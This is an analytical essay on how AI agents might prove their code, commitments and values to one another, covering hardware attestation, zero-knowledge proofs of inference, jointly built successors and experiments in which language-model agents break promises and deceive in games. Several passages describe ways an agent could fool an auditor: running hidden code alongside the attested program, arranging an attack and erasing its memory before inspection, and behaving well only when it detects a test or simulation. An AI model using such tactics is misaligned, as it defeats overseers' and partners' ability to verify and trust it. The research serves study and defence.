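An agent could show an auditor a true copy of its code but act through a second version, kept on another machine and switched off until the inspection is over. One participant in the discussion thinks that detailed logs could convince an auditor that certain code is running, but could not rule out other code running alongside it. The participant suggests keeping the machine too busy to run anything else. If a machine can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 30, the auditor sets puzzles that take up the other 70.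 But if the machine's owner can solve those puzzles with only 40 units, 30 are left over, enough to run a second program as large as the first.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that an agent could change its surroundings before it opens itself to inspection. It might schedule an attack from another server, erase its own memory of the plan, and then pass an honest inspection.

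A simulated agent may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave well until the test ends. Suppose a partner simulates an exploiter once and then copies the action it saw. An exploiter that can't tell simulation from reality has to act the same way in both, so it does best to cooperate and get 3. Now suppose it has a clue, such as an odd clock, that is right with probability *a* in each setting. If it cooperates only when the clue points to a simulation, its average payoff is

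*a*(5*a* + 3(1 − *a*)) + (1 − *a*)*a* = 4*a* + *a*².

The first term covers the cases in which the partner has seen the exploiter cooperate. The total exceeds 3 when the clue is right more than about 65% of the time, and an exploiter that acts on the clue only occasionally benefits once the clue is right 60% of the time. The partner can make exploitation harder by running ten simulations and cooperating only if the exploiter cooperates in all of them. The exploiter then needs a clue that is right about 94% of the time, if the clue's errors are independent across runs.

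### Building a successor together

In an early proposal, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggests that two AIs that want to cooperate could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they own. Dai compares them with two companies that can either trade or merge. Merging saves the companies from enforcing contracts against each other, but they still have to keep their managers and staff working in the owners' interest. The AIs could avoid both problems. They would need to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought "seems much easier" than verifying the code of an AI that already exists.

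Tim Freeman suggested a related way for a single agent to prove its code. The agent builds a new machine from scratch to run the code it has declared, while its partner watches every step. The agent then hands all its resources to the new machine. The partner doesn't need to understand the old agent, because the old agent no longer controls anything.

Agents can arrange a merger so that neither gains by refusing to hand over control. For example, two exploiters could program their joint successor to cooperate for both of them if both hand over control. If only one does, the successor defects on its behalf. The incentives are the same as with the copy-checker, but here the agents know the successor's code because they watched each other build it.

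The procedure requires a site that both agents can observe completely and parts that neither has tampered with. Both agents must also understand the design well enough to spot a trap in it, and they must hand over everything that matters, since an agent that keeps a secret factory or a backup copy can attack the other while the successor deals honestly on its behalf. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* objects that a joint successor therefore only moves the trust problem somewhere else. That seems right about hidden assets, but a new machine that both agents have watched from the start should be easier to check than an old one that its owner has had years to prepare.

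The successor also needs to know what each agent values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies here too if either agent can refuse to merge. Joint construction can bind agents to a bargain, but it doesn't make them honest about the terms they would accept.

Leskelä considers a more modest option, in which agents jointly build an arbitrator that only checks whether their commitments are sincere. It has no goals of its own and far more computing power than the agents. Since they all watch its construction, each can be fairly confident that no other agent has biased it. But the arbitrator would take a lot of resources to build, and it would have to keep growing as the agents did. They would build it only if the deals it made possible were worth more than the resources it used.

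### Attestation, step by step

Many processors already on sale offer a limited substitute for the watching partner. They can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The processor can then confirm which program is running inside, which engineers call attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

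1. When a program loads into the sealed area, the platform measures it by computing a hash, a short string that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone had changed a single character of the program.
2. After the program has received an input and produced a response, it requests a signed document. This contains the program's hash and a second hash that covers the input and the response. The platform signs it with a secret key that the program's owner is not supposed to be able to reach.
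3. The recipient checks the signature against the platform's published key. It also computes both hashes for itself, from the program it expected and the messages it saw, and compares them with those in the document.

A recipient can include a random number in its request, so that the agent can't reuse an old document.

Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives and sends. The hash covers the guardrail's code, which is public. The agent itself stays secret and loads later, so the hash gives no information about it. The researchers tested the system on Amazon's servers with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When they simulated tampering, the recipient's check caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response.

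The system increased response times by 34% on average. Its server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the guardrail and everything it depends on have to fit in memory. That is still cheap for any deal worth more than a few dollars.

The proof does not cover the language model, which ran outside the sealed area on its provider's servers, so users had to decide separately whether to trust the provider. One of the guardrails recognised only 54% of unsafe content. Because a guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety.

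Attestation is weakest against whoever owns the machine. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory, SecurityWeek reported. The stolen keys also let an attacker run AI software without protection while Nvidia's system still certifies it as protected. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its design does not cover physical attacks. A partner is safer if the agent runs in the data centre of a company that neither side controls, but the partner then has to trust that company.

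Imperfect attestation can still be useful. Suppose 40% of agents are reciprocators and the rest are exploiters, and every agent presents an attestation that it runs a program that cooperates. Some exploiters can forge theirs and then defect, while the others have to run the program they attest to. Cooperating is worthwhile for a reciprocator if at least half of the attestations are genuine, which is true as long as no more than five in six exploiters can forge one. In the same population, declarations of good values would not support any cooperation.

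An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompts and tools as well as its code. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that combines hashes of all four into a single identity. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes similar checks for agents from different organisations, but tests them only in a simulation. The simulated system checks an agent before it runs but doesn't recheck other agents that a request reaches later. According to Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, several of the hardware parts are mature enough for limited use, but no established framework yet protects an agent from end to end.

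### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to show that its answer came from a particular neural network without revealing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Neither side would have to trust a chip maker.

The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the owner from swapping them later. The owner then supplies a proof with each answer. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains, the recipient's check succeeds exactly when some set of weights matches the commitment and, in a network of the declared design, produces that answer from the given input.

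These proofs have been extremely slow for large models. One system needed 803 seconds for each token, or short piece of text, from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, according to *DiFR* (2025). Researchers have since developed lighter methods that give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to the whole computation and reveals only a sample of it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. By comparison, a full zero-knowledge proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) presents another lighter method, which adds about 1% to a model's running time. Full proofs are improving too. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, the work of producing a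 proof depends only on the weights that an answer uses.

Faster proofs don't change what the recipient learns. An owner can commit to any weights, and the attack in *Hollow-LLM Attack* relies on weights that take almost no computation to run. An exploiter could likewise commit to the weights of an exploitative network and truthfully prove that this network wrote its friendly message.

An agent might instead try to prove that its code is safe without revealing the code. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, see two obstacles. First, a proof about a piece of code doesn't show that the agent in the conversation is running it. Second, the properties that matter to a partner, such as the absence of known weaknesses, are hard to express in the form such a proof requires. Attestation covers the running program, but it identifies that program by a hash, which is of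 little use to a partner that doesn't know what code the hash stands for.

Allen and colleagues suggest putting a language model inside a sealed area of the hardware to read the agent's secret code and issue a verdict, which the hardware ties to the code's hash. When the agent later runs, it attests to the same hash, so its partner has an assessment of the running code without having seen it. This would also help with DiGiovanni and Clifton's problem of sharing code without revealing the agent's private information. But the assessment depends entirely on the model's judgement, and Allen and colleagues leave open how well the model would handle code written to deceive it.

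### From running code to conduct

Knowing which program is running settles how it will act only if somebody can work that out from the code.

| What an agent wants to prove | Available evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A particular program is running | Attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof with each answer | Somebody forges a signature, or another program acts elsewhere |
| The program will act in a certain way | A mathematical proof, tests, or a wrapper that blocks other actions | A situation arises that the evidence does not cover |
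| The program has certain values | Its training, its past conduct, or a study of its internal workings | Different values would have produced the same evidence |

It is increasingly realistic to prove mathematically that ordinary software meets a specification. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems' success rate at proving this for existing code rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the systems also had to write the code, they succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. But somebody has to write the specification first, and nobody knows how to specify "does not exploit a well-meaning partner" for a large neural network.

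Tests can miss rare behaviour. An agent that defects in one situation out of 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. An agent that can recognise a test can pass every one and still defect when it isn't being tested.

A short program placed between the network and the outside world can avoid some of these problems. In the running example, this wrapper could send "cooperate" whatever the network recommends. A partner that checks the wrapper's attestation then knows what the agent will do without knowing anything about the network. In a long collaboration, though, a wrapper would have to evaluate actions its author did not anticipate, and even Jin and colleagues' guardrail, which had a narrower task, made many mistakes.

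*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to an agent's conduct as it happens, by checking its observed actions against limits derived from the job it is authorised to do. This would help a partner that can withdraw at the first sign of a violation, but would not help much in a single irreversible deal.

An agent can also change course because of something it reads. Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, but Forough and colleagues point out that text hidden in a document can redirect a language model's plans. This doesn't change the agent's code or weights, so their hashes still match. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, which is a safer assumption for ordinary software than for a language model. Omega therefore also limits what an agent can do by checking each outside action against a policy.

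### Why values are hardest to prove

If an agent is a hand-written program, its values might be written explicitly in its code. For example, a reciprocator's code could contain a payoff table with a 2 where an exploiter's has a 5. A partner could read the table, but it would also have to check that the rest of the program used it.

Training a neural network adjusts billions of weights together, and if the network ends up with aims, nobody has written them down anywhere in it. A hash of the weights can identify the network exactly, but it does not show what the network wants. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that sealed hardware, audit records and proofs of a model's output also cannot verify that an agent's intent is legitimate.

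Greater intelligence may not be enough to read a network's aims from its weights. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. After years of effort, researchers still mostly don't understand how the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* works, even though it has only 302 neurons. Leskelä expects anyone judging an AI's honesty would have to rely partly on indirect evidence, including its origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

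An agent may eventually be able to prove something about how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training. In its tests on 512 tokens of text, the time to produce a proof rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a proof of training is informative about an agent's values only to the extent that the training reliably produces them. If a certain kind of training produces a reciprocator 70% of the time, even a perfect proof that an agent received it should leave a partner only 70% sure that the agent is a reciprocator. That would be enough for cooperation in the running example, but not in Skyrms's stag hunt, where a hunter needs to be 75% sure.

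Past conduct is similarly limited as evidence of what an agent wants, because an exploitative agent that expects an audit behaves like one that reciprocates cooperation. Reading intent from the internal activity of an agent's neural network could help tell the two apart, if the method worked on agents that had reason to defeat it.

Leskelä also describes a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AIs may redesign themselves to be easier to read if transparent agents get better deals. The first powerful systems would then be poor at proving their values, but their successors might be much better at it. Even so, a less capable partner might not understand what it was reading.

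### The agent that receives the proof

A sound proof is useful only to a partner that can check it, and an AI agent may be badly placed to do so. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, writes that AIs are in a "very vulnerable epistemic position" because people control much of what they remember and perceive. Developers also test AIs in invented situations, so an AI has reason to doubt that an offer it receives is real. Finnveden is writing about deals between AIs and humans, but an agent that negotiates with another AI has the same weakness.

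Checking a digital signature takes a long, exact calculation. Finnveden knows of no scheme that would let a language model do this in a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next token. The model has to use an outside tool, which returns a message such as "signature valid". Anyone who controls the connection between the model and the tool can send that message without checking the signature.

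An attacker who controls an agent's memory can deceive it more easily still. Suppose each forged proof has a 10% chance of fooling the agent, and the attacker can wipe the agent's memory after each failure and try a new forgery. The agent would experience every attempt as the first, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be about 65%.

An agent's principal usually wants it to have accurate information, and could check a partner's proof for it. The risk of deception is greater if the principal wants the agent to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, or if an outsider has a copy of the agent's model and can practice the deception on that copy first.

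One of Finnveden's remedies is an "honesty string", a piece of text that a developer promises never to combine with a lie. The developer teaches its models to recognise the string and by default blocks everyone else from sending it. A developer could reserve a similar string for attestations it has checked. The developer would then assess the proof, and the agent would rely on the developer's word. The block works only on systems the developer controls, so it would not protect a copy of the model that somebody runs elsewhere.

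## What experiments show about the declarations of present AI agents

Until an agent can prove what it wants, its partner has to judge it largely by what it says and does. Researchers have begun to measure how reliable language models' statements are, mostly by testing declared actions, such as a promise to cooperate. Only a few experiments come close to testing declared values.

### Promises that experimenters assigned

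*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games with three to five players. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, people who have agreed to split a bill equally each order a cheap or an expensive dish. The prompt gave the rules, told the model to maximise its own payout, and listed what it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private. That action differed from the announced one in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

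Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same set of situations. The experiment therefore shows how a model treats a promise assigned to it, but not whether it would make a promise it meant to break. An agent might ignore an assigned promise because it would never have made that promise itself.

As a baseline, a model whose actions did not depend on its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two actions and five sixths of the time in the three with six, which averages to two thirds if all six games count equally. GPT-5-mini's average rate of broken promises was 66.7% at every group size, and only the small Qwen model's was below 54%. For most models, the assigned promise seems to have had little influence on the action.

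The models broke their promise 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when it would benefit them at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model broke a promise. Most models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly optimising their payoffs without reflection, not setting out to deceive. But the models were asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it.

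### Promises that agents made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that removed the main limitation. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then acted. The table gives examples from groups in which all five agents ran on the same model.

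| Model | Few announcements broken | Many announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that expects high effort from the others does best to match it. An agent whose promise is believed therefore has reason to keep it, as in a stag hunt. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. GPT-5.2's results therefore fit the theory of cheap talk well. Llama's results are stranger, because its agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, while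 the GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of which ordered the expensive dish, earned 2.00.

Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This looks like the opposite of the unreflective behaviour in the first study, but in the new procedure each agent had to write down its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

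Experience sometimes made agents more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

Selfishness and dishonesty don't always go together either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents could contribute up to 20 tokens to their group. Without a manager or communication, Grok contributed an average of 1.52 tokens and Qwen contributed none. Yet Grok's deception rate was 0.9%, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises.

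A sincere promise can also fail because somebody talks the agent out of it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models and models that reason before answering dropped a promise when anyone directly told them they could, even someone other than the person they had made it to. Smaller models instead kept promises even after the person entitled to release them had done so. Giving the models an explicit rule about who may release a promise corrected the tendency to drop promises too readily.

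### How much a message reveals

A count of broken promises doesn't measure how much a listener can learn. An agent that always did the opposite of what it said would break every promise, but its words would predict its actions perfectly. Mutual information is a better measure. It starts from the uncertainty about an action *A*, which information theorists call its entropy:

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*).

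This is 1 bit if an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 0 if its action is certain. The mutual information between a message *M* and the action is

*I*(*M*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *M*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty that remains after hearing the message.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used this measure in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the exploiter's payoffs from the running example. All the agents ran on the model Gemma-3-12B, but the prompt gave each a hidden persona. Neutral agents had no special instructions. Benevolent agents were told to care about their opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive. Deceptive agents were told to care more about their own payoff and were allowed to mislead their opponent. Games lasted 30 rounds, and a random error reversed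 10% of actions, so a defection could be an accident. Each pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

| Persona | Information about the agent's next action | False cooperative messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.49 bits | 1.1% |
| Benevolent | 0.50 bits | 0% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 bits | 84% |

If an agent cooperates half the time, messages that are right 89% of the time would give a listener half a bit of information about whether it will cooperate, and messages that are right 58% of the time would give 0.02 bits. The deceptive agents' figure is low partly because they nearly always defected, which left little uncertainty for any message to remove.

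These figures describe each persona separately, but an agent dealing with a stranger would not know which persona it faced. Suppose 40% of agents are benevolent, 60% are deceptive, and all of them promise to cooperate. At the rates in the table, 49.6% would keep the promise, just short of the 50% that a reciprocator needs.

Over repeated rounds, honest agents gained from talking because they could explain a defection and propose cooperating again. After both players had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation was 9% without messages and 22% with them.

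### When talk drives out deceivers and when it feeds them

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then used the average payoffs from these games to simulate evolution, in which more successful personas became more common. Because they had a limited number of games, they repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the results.

Without messages, a population of neutral agents could resist invasion by the other personas in 86% of resamples, and a population of deceivers could in 26%. With messages, deceivers died out and populations mostly moved towards benevolent agents, which could resist invasion in 70% of resamples. Partners soon stopped cooperating with an agent that broke its promises. A deceiver averaged 1.69 a round against neutral agents, which averaged 2.33 with each other.

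The result reversed in a public-goods game. In each round, four agents chose whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the apples, and cleaners got nothing. The apples would eventually run out unless about two agents cleaned each round. The table shows average payoffs per round for one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
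| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when messages were allowed, so there were more apples, and the deceiver took most of them. The prompt listed everyone's past actions, so the benevolent agents could see that the deceiver wasn't cleaning. But they could not exclude it from the harvest, and if they stopped cleaning, they would also hurt one another.

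Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to this inability to withhold cooperation from one partner. That is plausible, but the second game also had more players, different payoffs and public rather than private messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Looking for a lie inside the model

A listener that could inspect an agent's neural network might not need to rely on the agent's words. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text. They took activations from layer 32 of 48 at the moment a deceptive agent stated its chosen action. The probe had to distinguish rounds in which the agent had promised to cooperate but planned to defect from rounds in which it had planned to cooperate but the random error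 made it defect.

Each classifier's score is the chance that it would rank a random planned lie above a random accident, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activation probe scored 1.00. A classifier that used facts from the prompt scored 0.76, one that read the message scored 0.65, and one that read the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

The probe's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 1,261 rounds in the comparison, only 25 were accidents, all from one model playing one persona. The probe also read the activations just as the model was declaring its action, which was "defect" in every planned lie and "cooperate" in every accident. It may therefore have detected only which word the model was producing, whereas a partner would need to detect the plan before the deal. The agent also had no reason to hide its activations from the probe,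 as a real exploiter might.

### Whether agents respond to what a message means

Messages could change an agent's behaviour even if the agent ignored their meaning, since any extra text in a prompt can affect a language model. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each agent could send one sentence before acting, this fell to 18.9%, and the agents also cooperated more often.

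To find out why, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text in place of the latest message. The table shows how much each text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means switching increased.

| Text shown to the agent | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
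| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Message content clearly matters for Qwen. A real message made it much steadier than irrelevant text did, and irrelevant text that seemed to come from its partner made it less steady. Falcon responded about equally to a real message and to irrelevant text. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message made little difference compared with no message, but irrelevant text that seemed to come from a partner made both less steady. Granite had become far steadier over whole games with messages, so most of that effect must come from something other than the latest message, such as earlier messages or Granite's own words.

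Part of the steadying effect may also come from messages correcting an odd tendency of small models to switch actions every round. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's did this, even in a game where cooperating is always best.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested messages with no agreed meaning in *When Numbers Start Talking* and found better evidence that agents respond to content. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large and could send only ten short numbers. In one-shot games, the agents' actions depended on numbers that the agents themselves had produced, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. This helped or harmed cooperation depending on the model, so a partner can't assume that a message that reassures one model will reassure another.

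### Reading and writing programs

An agent's code gives a reader more evidence of what it will do than a promise does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

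That accuracy would be very useful in the running example. Suppose 40 of 100 programs cooperate, and a reader misjudges 12% of each kind. The reader would approve about 35 cooperative programs and 7 others, so about 83% of the approved programs would cooperate. But unlike an exploiter, the people who wrote the test programs weren't trying to fool a language model.

In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs for each other to read. Payoff-maximisers had instructions to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deception, and deceptive agents to deceive where that helped. Over ten stages, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and write a new one, which received the opponent's current code as input. GPT-4o classified the tactics. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote misleading code with any frequency.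 Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the payoff-maximisers exploited cooperative agents to some extent.

The programs relied on reading code mainly in the first stage. Later, they responded more to how the opponent had played, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit for tat. The experiment therefore shows that these agents can use shared code, but not that shared code sustained their cooperation.

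Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution among the three groups of agents and found that readable code did not guarantee that the cooperative agents would win. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced the other two groups.

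### Tests that come closer to values

Some experiments give agents private objectives that they can reveal or hide. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a board game in which each of four players has a secret goal of conquering two regions and can make non-binding deals with the others. The agents' written reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations. In one game, an agent won an ally by hiding the fact that their objectives conflicted. The agents nevertheless kept 70.2% of their agreements, about the same share as human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the average agent did, in 31.2% of negotiations, but also kept more of its agreements (77.7%). A good record of keeping deals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is candid about its aims.

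*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Each agent's prompt states how much it values each outcome. The researchers compare these values with the ones the agent discloses in its messages, and count how often a discrepancy changes the result in the agent's favour.

Markets for expert services offer another test, because clients can't tell whether an expert is honest. A car owner, for example, may not know whether a repair was necessary. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model with an objective that clients could read. This let experts who cared about their clients win business from selfish ones. When clients couldn't see the objective, they trusted language models less than human experts. The disclosed objective worked as a signal, but the clients were people, and the experiment's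 rules guaranteed that the disclosure was true.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used AI agents running on GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients. The experts' prompts gave them different objectives, but clients saw only prices. Experts with a selfish objective, or none, consistently planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Instructing experts to care about fairness or the total payoff removed most of this fraud.

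In one version, experts could charge only for the treatment they gave, so prices could carry a signal. The cheap treatment cost an expert 2 and the expensive one 6. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9 on average. At those prices, an expert earns 3 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Experts with no objective charged 4 and 7 on average. At those prices, an expert earns more from the cheap treatment even when it won't solve the client's problem. Clients always went to the experts with no objective and never to the selfish ones, apparently because the former charged less. The selfish experts planned widespread fraud despite their equal margins, so their prices would have misled any client that understood the signal.

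Another kind of information about type is how similarly two agents make decisions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told nine models how similar their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma was to them, as a percentage. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

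The models paid little attention to where a similarity score came from. Three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. When models judged similarity by reading a partner's reasoning, they consistently rated other models as very similar to themselves. An exploiter might therefore win cooperation just by reporting a high score or reasoning in a familiar style.

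### Why a prompted persona is a weak stand-in for a value

Many of these experiments create "types" by adding a few sentences to a prompt. This makes it easy to know an agent's true type, which nobody can know for a trained model, but the added sentences also produce part of the result. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told benevolent agents in the prompt that they did not wish to deceive, and told deceptive agents that they could. The difference between 0.50 and 0.02 bits therefore partly measures how well Gemma follows instructions about honesty. It doesn't show whether, without such instructions, agents with good values would choose to be honest or agents with bad values would lie as clumsily.

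A persona may also fail to produce the preferences it describes. An agent that cares about its opponent's payoff as much as its own should value mutual cooperation at 6, cooperation by only one player at 5, and mutual defection at 2, so it should cooperate whatever its opponent does. Yet the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them. The prompt also told them to defend their score against exploitation, which explains some of the defections, but they behaved little like agents with the stated values.

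A value should influence an agent in many situations, including ones its instructions don't mention, whereas a persona assigned in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, and the model may treat it as a part to play. Erlei and Meub even told the model in their prompt to pretend to be a participant and not to break character. A model whose training had given it an exploiter's aims might hide them more consistently, and its activations might look quite different from those of a model following an instruction to deceive. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest letting personas emerge through selection instead of writing them into prompts.

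Prompted goals are a more realistic model of an agent's principal. A company may well tell its purchasing agent to get the lowest price by any legal means, and a partner would then want to know what the company wrote. Both Tirapongprasert and colleagues and Buscemi and colleagues hid each agent's persona from its partner. Researchers could instead let agents show each other their prompts, some genuine and some forged, and measure whether partners can tell the difference and how much a disclosed goal changes the partners' behavior.

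## Whether more credible signals lead to better outcomes

In the running example, credibility seems purely beneficial. When 40% of agents are reciprocators, making values visible raises the reciprocators' average payoff from 1 to 1.8 without harming exploiters, and binding conditional commitments give everyone a payoff of 3. Conditional disclosure can also make bargains efficient even when they depend on private values.

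*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) extends this hope to a general hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones, both in evolution, where single cells gave rise to many-celled animals, and in history, where tribes gave way to cities and states. But the paper lists ways the hypothesis could fail. Most of them don't apply to the running example, because its agents have no means of threatening each other and there are no third parties they could harm.

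### Threats become believable too

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a version in which two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or give way, and if both demand it, they go to war. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the country on the left.

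| | Other country demands | Other country gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country can commit, then in one equilibrium each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. If one country can visibly bind itself to demand the desert, the other does best to give way. There is no war, but the country that committed gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

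Now suppose both can commit, and neither sees the other's commitment until it is too late to withdraw its own. If the other country commits early with probability *r*, committing yields 2(1 − *r*) − 3*r* = 2 − 5*r* on average. A country that waits gets 0 if the other has committed. Otherwise they play the original game, where each averages 0.75, so waiting yields 0.75(1 − *r*) on average. Committing and waiting yield the same when *r* = 5/17, or about 29%. In that equilibrium, the chance of war rises from 6% to 12% and each country's average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.53, so both would be better off if neither could commit early.

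The forum post *The Commitment Races problem* argues that advanced AIs could get caught in races to commit first. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to threats it believes, so others gain by committing before it does. Each agent would benefit from learning more before it commits, but each also fears being second. The post imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullies, meaning anyone who demands more than is fair, but have slightly different standards of fairness. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. Threats of this kind are fairly rare among people, but the post points out that an AI might acquire a lifelong commitment to revenge through a change to its code.

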